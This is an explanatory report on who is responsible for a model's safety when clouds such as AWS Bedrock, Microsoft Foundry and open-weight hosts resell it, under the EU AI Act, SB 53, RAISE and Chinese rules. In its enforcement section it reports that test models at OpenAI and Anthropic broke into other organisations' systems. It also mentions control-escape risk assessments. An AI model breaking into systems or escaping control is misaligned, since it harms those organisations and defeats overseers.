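# Who is responsible for an AI model's safety when many clouds sell it

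## How one model reaches users through many sellers

Several companies often sell the same AI model. The developer, the company that trained the model, usually sells access itself. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the same model alongside their storage and computing services. Other firms build products on it, from coding assistants to tools that sort job applications, and sell those under their own names. If the model helps someone write malware, or misjudges people in a way nobody notices for months, it may be hard to tell which of these companies should have prevented the harm, and even harder to tell which of them could have. The answer depends partly on law, especially the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Much of the rest depends on engineering and contracts, which determine who runs the servers, who can change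 the software on them and who can read the requests.

Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell its Claude models. Reuters had obtained a confidential draft of the filing a month earlier. According to 龙's account of that draft in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11% in 2023, and the two clouds kept about 16 cents of each dollar that passed through them.

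OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, started selling through multiple clouds later. Its partnership with Microsoft had required software developers to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for most OpenAI services. The two companies revised that deal in April 2026, and a day later OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon would also sell the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). By September, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was selling what was then OpenAI's most capable model, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

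Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who counts as the seller for accounting purposes when a cloud sells a model. Anthropic books the full price of a cloud sale as its own revenue, arguing that it sets the price and delivers the service. 龙 writes that OpenAI has told investors this inflates Anthropic's figures by billions. Accounting rules don't decide who is responsible for a model's safety, but that question also involves who delivers the service, which varies by cloud.

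### The layers of a model service

When a customer sends a question to an endpoint, the address where a seller answers requests, several separate systems handle it, and a different company may control each one.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, stored as a set of files. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at any one step, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model, and its trained behaviour comes with it, including any habit of refusing certain requests. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a model whose developer has trained it to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Another company could override that refusal with further training, called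 fine-tuning.

Running a model is called inference. Inference software loads the model's weights onto chips, splits the customer's text into small units called tokens, and repeats the same calculation to produce the answer one token at a time. Whoever operates this software controls the servers and everything installed on them.

The software usually sends the model standing instructions ahead of the user's words, for example that it is an assistant for a bank and should not give tax advice. The company building the product normally writes these instructions and can change them in minutes without training the model.

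Classifiers are separate programs that read requests or answers and flag or block the harmful ones. Some come with the model, and others come from the cloud provider. According to AWS's entry for Claude Fable 5, the model includes classifiers on Amazon's cloud that block certain cybersecurity and biology content useful to both attackers and defenders. For many of the models on Azure, customers can turn on a Microsoft filter that screens prompts and answers.

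A model does not store its conversations, so a record exists only if an operator chooses to keep one. Without these records, nobody can monitor for misuse that shows up only across many requests, such as one account collecting the steps of an attack through two hundred harmless-looking questions.

The outermost layer is the finished product, with its interface and its connections to other software. Under the AI Act, this product is an AI system, and different rules apply to systems and to the models inside them. One company may supply both. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, contrasts ChatGPT, which OpenAI built around its own GPT model, with Copilot, which Microsoft built around a GPT model it did not train.

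A model's safety layers are easy to separate. A seller that receives only the weights gets the trained refusals, but no classifier, no logs and nobody monitoring the traffic. Much of the model's safety therefore depends on how many of these outer layers the developer still controls, which varies among the main ways of selling a model.

### Amazon Bedrock: the cloud runs the model

Bedrock is the AWS service that sells models from many developers. In each region where Bedrock operates, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per developer, which the Bedrock team owns and operates. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's inference and training software into that account. Developers cannot access the account, so they cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Anthropic likewise tells its customers in *Claude in Amazon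 Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* that its staff "have no access to the inference infrastructure".

At least two copies of the weights exist under this arrangement, the developer's original and the one on AWS's servers. AWS controls everything around its copy, including the usage limits and when new features arrive. A feature Anthropic has launched on its own service may therefore reach Bedrock later or not at all. Bedrock lacks code execution and web search, for example. AWS advertises Bedrock's own inference engine for GPT-6 Astra, so the software around the weights need not be the developer's.

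The developer can still deliver new versions and set conditions. Anthropic, for example, has made human review of traffic a condition of access to its Fable models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS staff review the traffic, which AWS stores for up to 30 days, and the developer receives none of it. A developer can therefore require monitoring that it can't do itself. If users of Claude on Bedrock find a way around its refusals, Anthropic will learn of it from AWS, from a customer, or when someone tries the same method on Anthropic's own servers.

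### Microsoft Foundry: the cloud sells and the developer runs

Microsoft Foundry is Azure's catalogue of models, and at first sight it looks like Bedrock. A customer logs in with a Microsoft account, picks Claude from a list and pays through the Azure bill. Behind the endpoint, however, stands Anthropic. It "operates the inference and is the data processor and SLA provider", as Microsoft puts it. (A data processor handles personal data on a customer's behalf; an SLA is a promise about uptime and service quality.)

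Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options that customers can choose between. Under "Hosted on Anthropic", requests go to Anthropic's own infrastructure. Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic runs the same kind of service on Microsoft's machines, so a copy of the weights must be stored there too, but Anthropic, not Microsoft, operates the software that uses them. The Azure option offers fewer features and models. It lacks the Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable, which Foundry customers can use only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

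In both cases, Anthropic can change the inference software and the classifiers without waiting for Microsoft, and Microsoft controls login, billing and the customer's access rights. The options differ in where data is stored. With Azure hosting, the prompts and answers that Anthropic retains stay on Azure, including those its safety systems have flagged, which Anthropic's staff can read for review. Classifier scores, account identifiers and usage figures go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure.

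Some buyers care which company runs a model, even when they buy it through the same platform. With OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft runs the inference and can keep the data in Europe. With Claude, Anthropic runs it, and the documentation still lists only a global option and a United States one. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) collected reactions from European customers, including a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason. The complaint is specific, but comments on LinkedIn and Reddit are thin evidence about a market.

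A single cloud may sell different models in different ways, or even the same model in two ways. AWS offers Claude through both Bedrock and a product named Claude Platform on AWS, so knowing that a company uses Claude on AWS is not enough to tell who operates the service. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, where new features appear on the day Anthropic launches them and both companies process the data. AWS warns customers that its own security certifications and audit reports do not cover this product.

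### Open weights: anyone with the hardware

Some developers publish their models' weights for download. Moonshot AI did so with Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Willison (2026) counted seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to competing hosts. Customers can ask OpenRouter for the cheapest host, the fastest one or a balance of the two. If they leave the choice to OpenRouter, consecutive answers may come from different companies' servers.

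Each host holds a full copy of the weights and decides which inference software to run, whether to add filters, and whether to keep logs. It can also change the weights or help its customers do so. For example, Together AI, one host of Kimi models, advertised fine-tuning of new Kimi models from the day of release. The host and any broker between it and the customer see the traffic, but the developer sees only what customers send to its own endpoint.

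Moonshot kept one form of control over hosts, its licence. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot could in principle use that agreement to require safety filters or incident reports from large hosts. Smaller hosts don't have to sign one, and the licence gives Moonshot no technical means of switching off a copy that someone has already downloaded.

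### How EU product law works

The AI Act grew out of EU law for physical goods. The template is the New Legislative Framework of 2008. The law firm Cooley (2025) counts 30 legal acts that follow it, covering products such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

EU law on toys, for example, sets general essential requirements, such as that a toy must not poison or choke a child. Technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose supply the measurements and test methods, and a manufacturer that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. Before selling the toy, the manufacturer must show that it meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Manufacturers of many goods may do this themselves, but for riskier goods an independent body must take part. The manufacturer then writes up the technical file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

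Companies further along the supply chain have lighter duties. An importer, which brings the toy in from outside the EU, checks that the manufacturer did the assessment and drew up the papers. A distributor, such as a wholesaler or a shop, checks that the mark and the instructions are there, and must not sell a toy it has reason to believe is unsafe. Both pass on warnings and complaints and help trace the product if something goes wrong. Market surveillance authorities, the national enforcement bodies, can test goods already on sale and order a company to correct, withdraw or recall them. Their powers come from a separate 2019 regulation, as the law firm CMS explains in *EU product rules overhaul*.

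This split is sensible because the company that designed the product knows how it works and can change the design, while a trader handles closed boxes. The law therefore requires the designer to prove the product is safe and the trader to check the packaging.

The AI Act keeps the roles from EU product law but renames some of them. The manufacturer becomes the provider, which is roughly whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its work. Importers and distributors remain. "Placing on the market" is the first supply in the EU, and every later supply is "making available". High-risk systems are those used in ways the Act lists as sensitive and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. They go through a conformity assessment and carry a CE mark. General-purpose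 AI models, which can do many kinds of task, carry no CE mark. Their providers must instead meet duties such as giving documentation to the companies that build on the model and, for the most capable models, testing for large-scale risks and securing the model against theft.

### Where a hosted model fits badly

The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) complains that the framework's definitions "were largely developed for tangible goods". Bitkom has an interest in finding the old rules unsuitable, since its members would like lighter ones, but it is right on this point, and the selling arrangements above illustrate the problem.

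A toy shop sells toys without running or altering them. AWS does more when it sells Claude on Bedrock, because it runs the model for each customer. It controls the inference software and the logs, and it can see misuse that Anthropic cannot. Checking a mark and some papers is a very light duty for a company with that much control. Microsoft, which sells Claude in Foundry, is closer to an ordinary trader, but it also has no physical product to inspect, since Claude is a service on machines that another company operates.

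A second difficulty is that product law applies its requirements at the time a product is first supplied, but a model service keeps changing afterwards. Its operator can replace a classifier or edit the instructions at any time. The service may then behave differently even though the weights are identical and the customer's endpoint looks the same.

A company that builds a high-risk system on a hosted model has a contract with the cloud, which Schnurr describes as an "intermediary input supplier". It may have no contract with the developer, even though the developer knows how the model was trained and tested.

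The scheme is still useful for software. The AI Act's recitals expressly count access through a programming interface as a way of placing a model on the market, so a developer can't avoid responsibility by arguing that it shipped nothing. A hosted service is also far easier to correct than a toy in one respect, because its operator can repair it for every customer at once, while a toy maker has to recall thousands of toys. Downloaded weights are worse than toys in that respect, because the developer can't recall copies from other people's disks.

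The European Commission is reviewing the general framework, partly because of digital products and complicated supply chains. It has grouped its separate reviews of standards, the 2008 rules and market surveillance under the name "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, June 2026). The law firm Travers Smith gave the third quarter of 2026 as the planned date for adoption.

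### One developer, three sellers and a hiring tool

Suppose developer D trains a closed model, whose weights it does not publish. Cloud A runs that model on its own servers, as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock. Cloud B resells access to D's servers, as Microsoft does with Claude under the "Hosted on Anthropic" option. D has also published the weights of another model, which host C serves. OpenAI likewise sells the closed GPT-6 Astra and has released the open-weight gpt-oss models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists both kinds, with different rules for storing their traffic.

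| Seller | Who holds the weights | Who can change the layers around them | Who sees the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | A has a copy that D cannot reach; D keeps the original | A; D only by delivering a new version or through its contract with A | A |
| Cloud B | D | D; B controls login, billing and access | D; requests enter through B's endpoint |
| Host C | C, and anyone else who has downloaded them | C, which can also alter the weights | C, and any broker that forwards the requests |

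Company H builds a CV-screening tool on the model that cloud A runs. An employer uploads a job description and four hundred applications, and the tool ranks the candidates with a one-sentence explanation for each. H writes the standing instructions, decides what the model reads and designs the screen where recruiters see the results. H cannot inspect the weights, and it uses the inference software as A supplies it.

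Hiring is on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, so H's tool is a high-risk system. H is its provider, and the employers who use it are deployers. The 2026 amendments delayed the rules for such systems. Once those rules apply, H will have to show before selling the tool that it is accurate and robust enough and that H has managed its risks. Much of the evidence concerns how D trained and tested the model, but H's contract is with A.

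## Who counts as the provider of the model

The AI Act places almost every duty concerning a general-purpose model on one company, the model's provider. H buys from cloud A, but whether the provider is D or A depends on a few definitions in the Act, not on H's contract.

### Provider, placing on the market and making available

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines a model's provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether or not they charge for it.

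A supply counts only if it is part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. If D is the first to sell access to European customers, that sale places the model on the market, and later sales by A, B or D only make it available. The July 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged, judging by the August text in *Article 3*, on a reference site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

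The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Besides a programming interface, a model can first reach the EU market through a cloud service, a public download, a copy on a customer's own servers, or a chatbot or phone app that contains it. A company can also place a model on the market without supplying it to anyone, if it uses the model in an internal process that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it only to decide on loans would probably be a provider.

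A developer that supplies a model in the EU counts as a provider wherever it is based. A developer based outside the EU, such as in San Francisco or Beijing, must appoint a representative in the EU before supplying the model there.

### What the provider owes

The guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose, however large it is.

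The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the provider's basic duties in their current form. The provider must document the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must give a second set of documents to companies that want to build systems on the model, so that they understand its abilities and limits and can meet their own duties. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to produce either set of documents, but it must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

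Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and the open-source exemption no longer applies. A developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, but the guidelines rule out the argument that filters or other safeguards have made it harmless. Safeguards count instead towards the work of reducing the risk.

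*Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires the provider of such a model to test it by current methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it from attackers.

D's duties therefore extend to places that D does not control. D must assess and reduce the risks that arise when A's customers use the model, although only A can read the traffic. D must also protect the copy of the weights on A's servers, in A's building. Articles 53 to 55 give D no rights against A for either purpose, so D has to obtain those rights by contract.

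### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

The articles are short, and a phrase like "mitigate possible systemic risks" doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or when it should stop a release. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Under Article 53, until the EU has a harmonised standard, a provider may rely on the Code to show that it complies, and a provider that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

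The Code's transparency chapter contains a form for the model documentation. Its copyright chapter includes rules for how a developer's web crawlers must treat sites that have opted out of AI training. The safety and security chapter is the most demanding and applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework that describes how it will decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. It must always examine whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, escape human control, or manipulate people on a harmful scale. It tests the model, makes the decision, and sends a report by the time of release to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models.

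The Code's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and releasing it in stages. D builds the first two into the weights, so every seller's copy has them. Filtering happens at the endpoint, and a filter works on A's servers only if A runs it. A developer that promises filtering under the Code therefore depends on the cloud to fulfill part of that promise.

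Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Amazon trains its own models and also sells other companies' models. Its signature commits it as the provider of its own models and does not make it responsible for Anthropic's Claude.

For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that this leniency ended on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

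### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical talks and to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the text of the detailed procedure for testing models and imposing fines, which took effect on 10 August.

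The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened a reporting channel for downstream companies. A week later the Commission said there were more than 30 recipients but did not name them. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star.

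The most serious case so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July both disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's had broken into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 11 September Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies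 as probes loom*).

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 3 leaves out models that a company uses for research or development before placing them on the market, and these incidents happened during testing. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. The research exception would be much harder to invoke if a model involved was already on sale in the EU.

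No publicly known enforcement has yet tested the position of a reseller, and the Commission may lack the means to do so. The European Commission's *Article 91* covers only information requests to the provider of the model concerned. For Claude on Bedrock, the Commission could use it to ask Anthropic about customers' traffic, but Anthropic has no access to the traffic logs. AWS does have access, but the Commission could not use the article to ask AWS unless AWS were itself the provider.

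### The case that a reseller owes nothing for the model

A's lawyers could argue that A fails the first condition for being a provider because it did not develop the model. They could add that D placed the model on the market when it supplied the model in the EU before A did, or at the latest when it delivered the model to A for sale there, so A only makes it available. In a similar case in the guidelines, a developer uploads its model to an online repository that another company hosts, and the developer remains the provider.

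A does not have the lighter duties of an importer or distributor either, because the AI Act uses both terms only for companies that supply AI systems. The Austrian regulator RTR lists six roles in the Act: provider, product manufacturer, authorised representative, importer, distributor and deployer. Only the provider and authorised representative roles apply to a model on its own. A company that sells access to somebody else's model, but not to an AI system, has no role in the Act.

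Most of this argument holds up. The repository example is its weakest part, because a repository stores files for download, while A runs the model, keeps the logs and decides when new features arrive. But the conclusion can stand without the example, because the definition of provider doesn't mention who runs the model. The guidelines also list cloud services among the ways a model can first reach the market, and nothing in them makes the cloud the provider for that reason alone.

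The word "first" is harder to apply. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, for its meaning. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer places each individual toy on the market, not the type of toy once. It is unclear what the individual item would be for a hosted model. If it is the model itself, D's first sale makes D the provider, whoever sells the model later. If each copy of the weights is a separate item, the copy on A's servers is first supplied when D delivers it to A, so D is still the provider.

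The difficult case is a delivery outside the EU. Suppose D hands the files to A in Virginia and sells nothing in Europe itself, and A then opens an endpoint for European customers. A is the first to supply the model in the EU, although it didn't develop it. If this were an AI system and A had a European branch selling it under D's name, the branch would be an importer, but the Act has no such role for models. The guidelines cover a similar case, in which a downstream company outside the EU builds the model into a system and sells the system in Europe. The model then counts as placed on the EU market, and its developer is the provider unless it has excluded the EU. The same reading makes sense for a bare endpoint, since D delivered the model to a cloud that it knew sold worldwide. This is an inference until the Commission or a court confirms it.

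### Whether a filtered endpoint is already a system

The argument for A also assumes that A sells a model rather than an AI system. Article 3 defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as text or decisions. An endpoint that runs a model on request fits that definition well. If the endpoint is a system, A may be its provider, because A assembled the inference software and the filters and sells the result under its own brand.

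Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the opposite reading. It describes a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Counting a programming interface as a way to place a model on the market would also make little sense if every interface turned the model into a system. Adding a filter doesn't obviously change this, since developers also run classifiers on their own endpoints and the Code of Practice treats filtering as a way to make a model safer. A plain endpoint with a filter is therefore probably still a model. Once A adds a chat window, web search and tools that let the model act, A is probably selling a system.

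Being the provider of a general-purpose system wouldn't make A the provider of the model. Under the guidelines, the company that builds a system is responsible for it, while the model's developer remains responsible for the model. A's new duties would be modest as long as its system isn't high-risk. They would include following the transparency rules that started to apply in August 2026, which require providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

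One of the 2026 amendments could matter more. It bans the sale of AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, if the maker intended that use or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and there are no reasonable safeguards to prevent it. The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, abuse detection, and monitoring for misuse where a provider keeps control through a platform. If a cloud's image generator counts as a system, the cloud can't leave all of these safeguards to the model's developer.

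B's position differs because D operates the service. If the endpoint B sells were a system, D would be its provider and B its distributor. But the checks the Act requires of distributors concern high-risk systems, so B would take on hardly any new duties.

### New names and models kept out of the EU

Suppose A sells the model under a name of its own and never mentions D. If A had commissioned the model from D and placed it on the market, the guidelines would treat A as the provider. If A only put a new label on a model that D had developed for general sale, A still hasn't developed it or had it developed. The Act does contain a rule that a company becomes the provider by putting its name on someone else's product, but the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, applies it to high-risk AI systems. No equivalent exists for models. (A cloud that retrains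 a model heavily may become a provider too, but for that reason and not because of the label.)

The developer can step out of the provider's role only if it has excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside systems meant for the EU. If another company then builds the model into a system and sells that system in Europe, that company becomes the provider of both the model and the system. The Future of Life Institute notes in its overview of the rules that without this exclusion, a developer could be within the Act's scope even if it sold its model only outside Europe.

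Some developers attempt this kind of exclusion in their licences. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, which appears to be a clear exclusion. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold the licence from companies based in the EU but allow people there to use products that contain the model. An American company could therefore build a product on Llama 4 and sell it to Europeans without breaching those terms, so Meta would probably remain the provider.

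The guidelines don't discuss a host that brings in an excluded model and sells access to it without building a system. By the literal definition, the host isn't a provider, since it developed nothing. But then Europeans could use a powerful model without anyone owing the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The Commission wrote its rule on exclusions to prevent such gaps, so it would probably treat the host as the provider. The host would then have to document training it never saw and test for systemic risks without the developer's help. For many hosts, it would be sensible to stop offering the model in Europe.

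### Clouds A and B and host C

D is the provider of the closed model whether a customer buys it through A or B. A has no obligations under Articles 53 to 55, even though it holds a full copy of the weights and all of the traffic. B has none either, which is easier to accept because B controls little beyond login, billing and access.

H is the provider of its hiring tool but not of the model inside it. H can expect D's documentation under Article 53 even though it pays A, because D must provide that documentation to any company that intends to build a system on the model.

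Host C owes nothing for the open-weight model, and the developer that published the weights is the provider. How much that developer owes depends on the licence and on the model's size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how to work this out. Training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token, so a model with 104 billion active weights reaches 10²⁵ operations at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens,

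or about 16 trillion. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion, so K3 needed only slightly more text than that to cross the line for systemic risk. It probably did cross it, and then publishing the weights exempts Moonshot from nothing. Even below the line, the exemption would be doubtful, since the Commission requires a licence that allows free use without monetisation, and Moonshot's requires large commercial hosts to sign a separate agreement.

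The Commission would therefore have to pursue a company in Beijing over a model that companies in Europe may be hosting. The hosts would be much easier to reach, and they could filter requests or take the model offline within minutes, but the duties in Articles 53 to 55 don't apply to them.

This result is hard to reconcile with the usual justification for the Act's scheme. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and that the Act largely respects this. The developer controls the design and the deployer controls daily use, so each is responsible for its own part. He also argues that open-source models are treated more lightly because the developer loses control after release. But his scheme has four actors: developers, companies that fine-tune a model, companies that build systems, and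 deployers. A cloud that runs another company's model is none of these. When D delivers a model to A, control over that copy passes to A, but D keeps all its duties and A takes on none.

There is still a good reason to make D the provider. If A, B and C each had to evaluate the same model for systemic risk, they would repeat the same tests without D's knowledge of how it was trained. But A could have some duties without becoming the provider, such as monitoring its traffic for misuse and answering the Commission's questions about that traffic. The Act imposes no such duties for a model on its own.

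### Developers in California and New York, operators in China

American state laws avoid most of these questions about first supply, names and excluded markets. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the total includes later fine-tuning. Developers whose group earned more than $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and assess catastrophic risks before releasing a new frontier model. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model, and the state can fine those above the $500 million line up to $1 million per violation.

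Under SB 53, the closed model's developer D has the duties if the model is large enough, and clouds A and B have none. Selling the model under A's name, or under a licence that kept it out of a particular market, would not change this. The law also covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, so a large developer can't avoid that duty by arguing that its model was still in the laboratory. The EU's case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether that argument succeeds.

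New York's RAISE Act, much like California's law, places responsibility on large developers, and resellers are no more responsible for D's model there than in California. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

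China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to whoever uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in China, including through a programming interface. That operator is responsible for the content, much as a publisher would be. If it finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. The rules do not cover a company that develops a model but offers no public service.

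A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Under technical guidance from 2024, the operator needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Products that only call a model that has already been through this process can use a lighter registration with the local authority, but they must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 full filings and 105 lighter registrations.

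If A sold D's model to the Chinese public through an open endpoint, A could be responsible for the service regardless of who trained the model. The operator of an app built on that endpoint would also be accountable, but the app could use the lighter route only if the model behind it had a filing. The measures probably wouldn't cover H's tool, because H sells it only to employers and it doesn't serve the public.

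The Chinese approach regulates the company that can immediately change a filter or block a user, which the EU's rules for models don't do. But an operator that only calls a model can't inspect its training, and the lighter registration makes sense only because someone upstream has already tested that model. The Chinese approach also checks business services less strictly than public chatbots, even when both run on the same weights.

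## When changing or rebranding a model moves the duties

D's model rarely reaches users unchanged. Cloud A may compress it to save memory, a bank may train it further on its own documents, and H turns it into a hiring tool. Such a change can make another company the provider, but EU law has different tests for models and high-risk systems. For a model, the Commission's test depends mainly on how much computing the change took. For a high-risk system, the test in Article 25 of the AI Act depends on whose name is on the product, what it is for and whether its risks have changed. A company can therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything, and it can retrain a model without taking on any duties for that model.

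### The one-third line for models

According to the Act's recitals, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream company becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

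The estimate used above for Kimi K3, about six operations per active weight per token, also applies here. Suppose D's closed model has 100 billion weights, all active at each step, and D trained it on 50 trillion tokens. Training then took 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the one-third line is 10²⁵. (This equals the Act's threshold for systemic risk only because of the numbers in this example.) A customer that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, the length of several hundred novels, uses 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/170,000 of the line.

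The guidelines also estimate computing from hardware. If an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed, as in one of the Commission's worked examples, the amounts convert into hours on a single chip:

| | Operations | Tokens | Hours on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's original training | 3 × 10²⁵ | 50 trillion | 17 million |
| One-third line | 10²⁵ | 17 trillion | 5.6 million |
| Line if the customer can't estimate D's total | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 trillion | 1.9 million |
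| The customer's fine-tuning | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 100 million | 34 |

The customer could finish in a day and a half on one chip. To reach the one-third threshold within a year, it would need about 640 chips running continuously.

The third row covers customers who can't know or estimate the original total, because developers of closed models often publish neither the number of weights nor the number of tokens. The Commission then replaces the total with a legal threshold, which puts the line at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. This line is usually lower than it would be if the customer knew the total. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, it would be a hundred times lower, though still far above ordinary fine-tuning.

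A company whose modification meets the Commission's criterion has to document only that modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and expects the number to grow as companies use more computing power to modify models.

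### A cloud that compresses the model

Cloud A can make the model cheaper to run by quantising it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 50 at 4 bits.

If D does this itself, or A does it on D's behalf, the Commission regards the result as the same model and D keeps its duties. If A does it on its own initiative, A counts as a possible modifier. But simple rounding uses no training compute, so A still has no duties under the one-third test.

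The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, however, and the one-third threshold is only an indicator of that. Compression can affect a model's answers, and a very crudely compressed version might behave differently enough to count as significantly changed. But the Commission would have to argue this even though the compression fell below its own threshold.

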